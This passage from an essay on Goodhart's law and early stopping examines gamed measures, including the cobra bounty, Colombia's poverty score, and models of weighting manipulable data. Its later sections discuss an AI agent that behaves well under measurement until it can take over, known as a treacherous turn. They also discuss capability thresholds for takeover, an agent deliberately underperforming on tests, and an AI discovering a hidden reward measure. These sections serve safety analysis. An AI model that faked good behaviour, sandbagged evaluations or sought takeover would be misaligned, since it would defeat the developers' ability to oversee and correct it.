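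The story that people bred cobras for the bounty is probably false. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to a bounty the government of Madras introduced in 1872. The monthly count rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, and the government then cut the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that with so much wild land, the supply of snakes seemed endless anyway. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society called breeding "highly improbable". It attributed the rumour to people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward.

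The Friends of Snakes Society found no records from the time that mention a breeding operation or a prosecution. It is a conservation group with an interest in the matter, and missing records can't rule out some breeding. But the story is still poor evidence of how people respond to a reward. There is better evidence that officials running earlier wildlife bounties falsified records and paid inflated claims.

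### Colombia's poverty score

A poverty score in Colombia is a much better example, because the data show when the gaming began. From 1994, municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the program that calculated the scores and, some time after July 1997, explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

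In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people. Before 1998, there was no clear jump in the number of families at the eligibility threshold, a score of 47. In 1998, scores began to bunch just below the threshold and drop off sharply above it, and the gap grew until 2003. National household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, showed no such jump in 1993, 1997 or 2003. In one municipality, the records show about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31.

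Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, a third as many as should have qualified. Local politicians were probably responsible for much of this. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before a vote.

Before 1998, politicians had used the system differently. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose around elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one, changing the scores made more sense than doing more interviews.

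Early stopping could have partly worked here. If the government had retired the score in 1997, it would have had a few years of fairly honest data. But the gaming started when officials learned the formula, and nobody could have predicted from the early scores when that would happen. A yearly check of the distribution would have caught the gaming soon after it began, because the manipulation visibly distorted the distribution at the threshold. The same check would miss the broker's filter, because the scores that reach the city have the same distribution as before.

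### Relying less on a measure that people can game

Using a measure less can defeat gaming when people game it in proportion to what they gain. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to match an allocation, such as a search ranking, to a true trait η, such as a website's relevance. The decision-maker sees only x and puts a weight β on it. People differ in their ability to game, γ, and inflate x more when it counts for more:

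x = η + βγ.

The allocation is βx plus a constant. If η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error with the best constant is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from ignoring honest information, and the second is the error from gaming that affects the decision. A naive designer would estimate β from data collected before anyone had a reason to game, and choose a weight of 1. The error is then 1, the same as from ignoring the data. If the designer keeps re-estimating the weight as people adapt, it settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

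Accuracy rises with the weight, peaks and then falls, so stopping below the weight fitted to the data gives better accuracy. The designer then has to resist raising it later. People game the measure less at a weight of 0.59, so a fit to the new data will give 0.74, and adopting that weight brings the gaming back. The designer also has to know how strongly people respond to the weight. The broker's rule, by contrast, stays the same however hard the city selects, so the city can't discourage it by selecting less.

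Another way to rely less on a measure is to set a standard that people have to meet instead of rewarding ever higher scores. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends this in some cases, such as sales bonuses for reaching a target, but warns that it doesn't eliminate gaming. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began to treat the cap as a target. Colombia's threshold of 47 was also such a standard, and it made small changes very valuable to families just above it.

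### An agent that behaves well while measured

In the most worrying example in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the adversary is the AI system. The goal V is that the system does what people want forever. The proxy U is that it does what people want in training, while it lacks the power to take over. The agent's own goal W is whatever it would do with the universe if it could. Good behaviour in training then also serves W, because it keeps the agent in use until it has enough power to stop cooperating, a switch known as a treacherous turn.

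Suppose an agent's usefulness rises throughout training, and its developer can measure it perfectly at every checkpoint. An honest agent and a strategic one produce the same rising curve, so a rule that stops training when performance falls will stop neither. In the earlier cases, better measurements could usually reveal the turning point. Here, better measurements of past behaviour don't help, because the past behaviour really was good. Keeping copies from earlier in training doesn't help either if the agent's first bad act is irreversible.

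*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives two reasons why adversarial failures are hard to see under weak optimization. An adversary doesn't want to start manipulating until testing is over, and adversaries produced by a system's own optimization don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough. The first reason counts against early stopping, because the tests will look fine for as long as the developer keeps testing. The second counts in its favour, because weak enough optimization won't produce the adversary.

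The paper adds that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at increasing levels of optimization, with the adversarial kind last. That order seems reasonable for adversaries that optimization creates, but it doesn't hold for people present before it starts, like the broker, who profits as soon as the city discards its first few bids.

Training won't necessarily produce a strategic agent, even if, as *Embedded Agency* argues, a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some adversarial strategies. If an honest agent and a strategic one earn the same score on everything measured, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily.

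### Stopping as a limit on capability

A developer can prevent a treacherous turn by stopping training before the agent is capable of one, even if the developer can't tell whether the agent is strategic. In the example, suppose a strategic agent could take over once its usefulness reached 60. If training stops at 50, the developer gets 50 from either kind of agent. If training continues to 100, the developer gets 100 from an honest agent and −1,000 from a strategic one, which takes over. Stopping is better if the chance that the agent is strategic is above 50/1,100, or about 4.5%.

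This differs from stopping at a turning point because the developer is limiting what the agent can do, which makes the agent less useful even if it is honest. The developer also has to know roughly where the threshold is. Someone who believed it was at 80 and stopped at 70 would have stopped too late, and the training curve would not have shown the mistake. Gao and colleagues warn on the same basis that their smooth curves may fail for models able to manipulate a reward model.

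Testing for the dangerous ability directly would help, although a strategic agent might deliberately do badly. The threshold can also move after training ends, because an agent that couldn't take over from inside a test environment might manage it once someone gives it money, tools or access to other systems. People therefore have to limit what they let the agent do as well as how long they train it.

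When adversarial options are rare, a milder limit can be enough. *Embedded Agency* discusses quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction f of options drawn from a trusted source. If the proxy overestimates the options by at most c on average, it overestimates the chosen one by at most c/f on average. For example, suppose one plan in 10,000 is sabotage. Picking at random from the top 1% by score gives at most a 1% chance of sabotage, even if every sabotaged plan is in that group. Picking the highest-scoring plan from a very large pool could give sabotage every time.

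The guarantee requires a trustworthy source of options, and it is unclear where one would come from. Plans written by a strategic agent don't qualify, because sabotage may not be rare among them. People are also tempted to keep lowering f, because results seem to improve until the method fails, possibly without warning.

### Secret proxies and very simple ones

Garrabrant first suggests hiding the measure, for example by not telling employees how the company evaluates them. In the bidding example, a broker who knew nothing about the scoring errors couldn't favour overrated bids, and the average commission would stay at zero. But a broker who guessed the sign of the error correctly three times out of four would still get half the commission of one who always knew it.

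Secret measures also tend to become known. Manheim points out that people can infer a measure from who gets rewarded, and that managers judged on the results may leak it. A secret measure therefore works best when used once and then replaced, like exam questions in schools. The people being measured also need to understand the goal, or they won't know what to work towards.

When Colombia replaced its poverty score in 2003, it kept the new formula secret. According to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a report by CONPES, the country's council for economic and social policy, people soon began asking officials to record their homes in a poorer class of neighbourhood, which lowered their scores. A third version, used from 2011, let municipalities calculate a preliminary score before submitting their data, so officials and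 residents could work out which answers lowered it. When one family reported moving from a house to a single room, with no other change, its score fell from 12 to 5.1.

From 2011 to 2015, the number of people with scores below 30, low enough to qualify for almost every national programme, grew by 13% a year, while the whole register grew by 4.4% a year and poverty fell. CONPES also blames outdated weights in the formula, so gaming may not explain all of the growth. Still, anyone who can submit answers and see the resulting score can learn to game the formula without seeing it.

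Garrabrant expects secrecy about the measure to help only against adversaries that are not superintelligent. An AI system in training is also in a good position to discover a hidden measure, because it makes a huge number of attempts and receives a reward for each one.

The other suggestion is to use a very simple proxy and optimize it extremely hard. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes going to Mars. If they use a complicated search to find a plan, an adversary within the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets them to Mars but also kills them. If they instead search for the fastest way to Mars, any plan with a hidden extra step probably takes longer than one without it, so the search would reject it. Stopping this search early would be a mistake, because it might return a plan with an extra step before it finds a faster one.

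But Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the fastest route would probably involve more acceleration than a human body can survive and nanobots that never switch off. Even if the adversary were gone, the travellers would still die because of extremal Goodhart.
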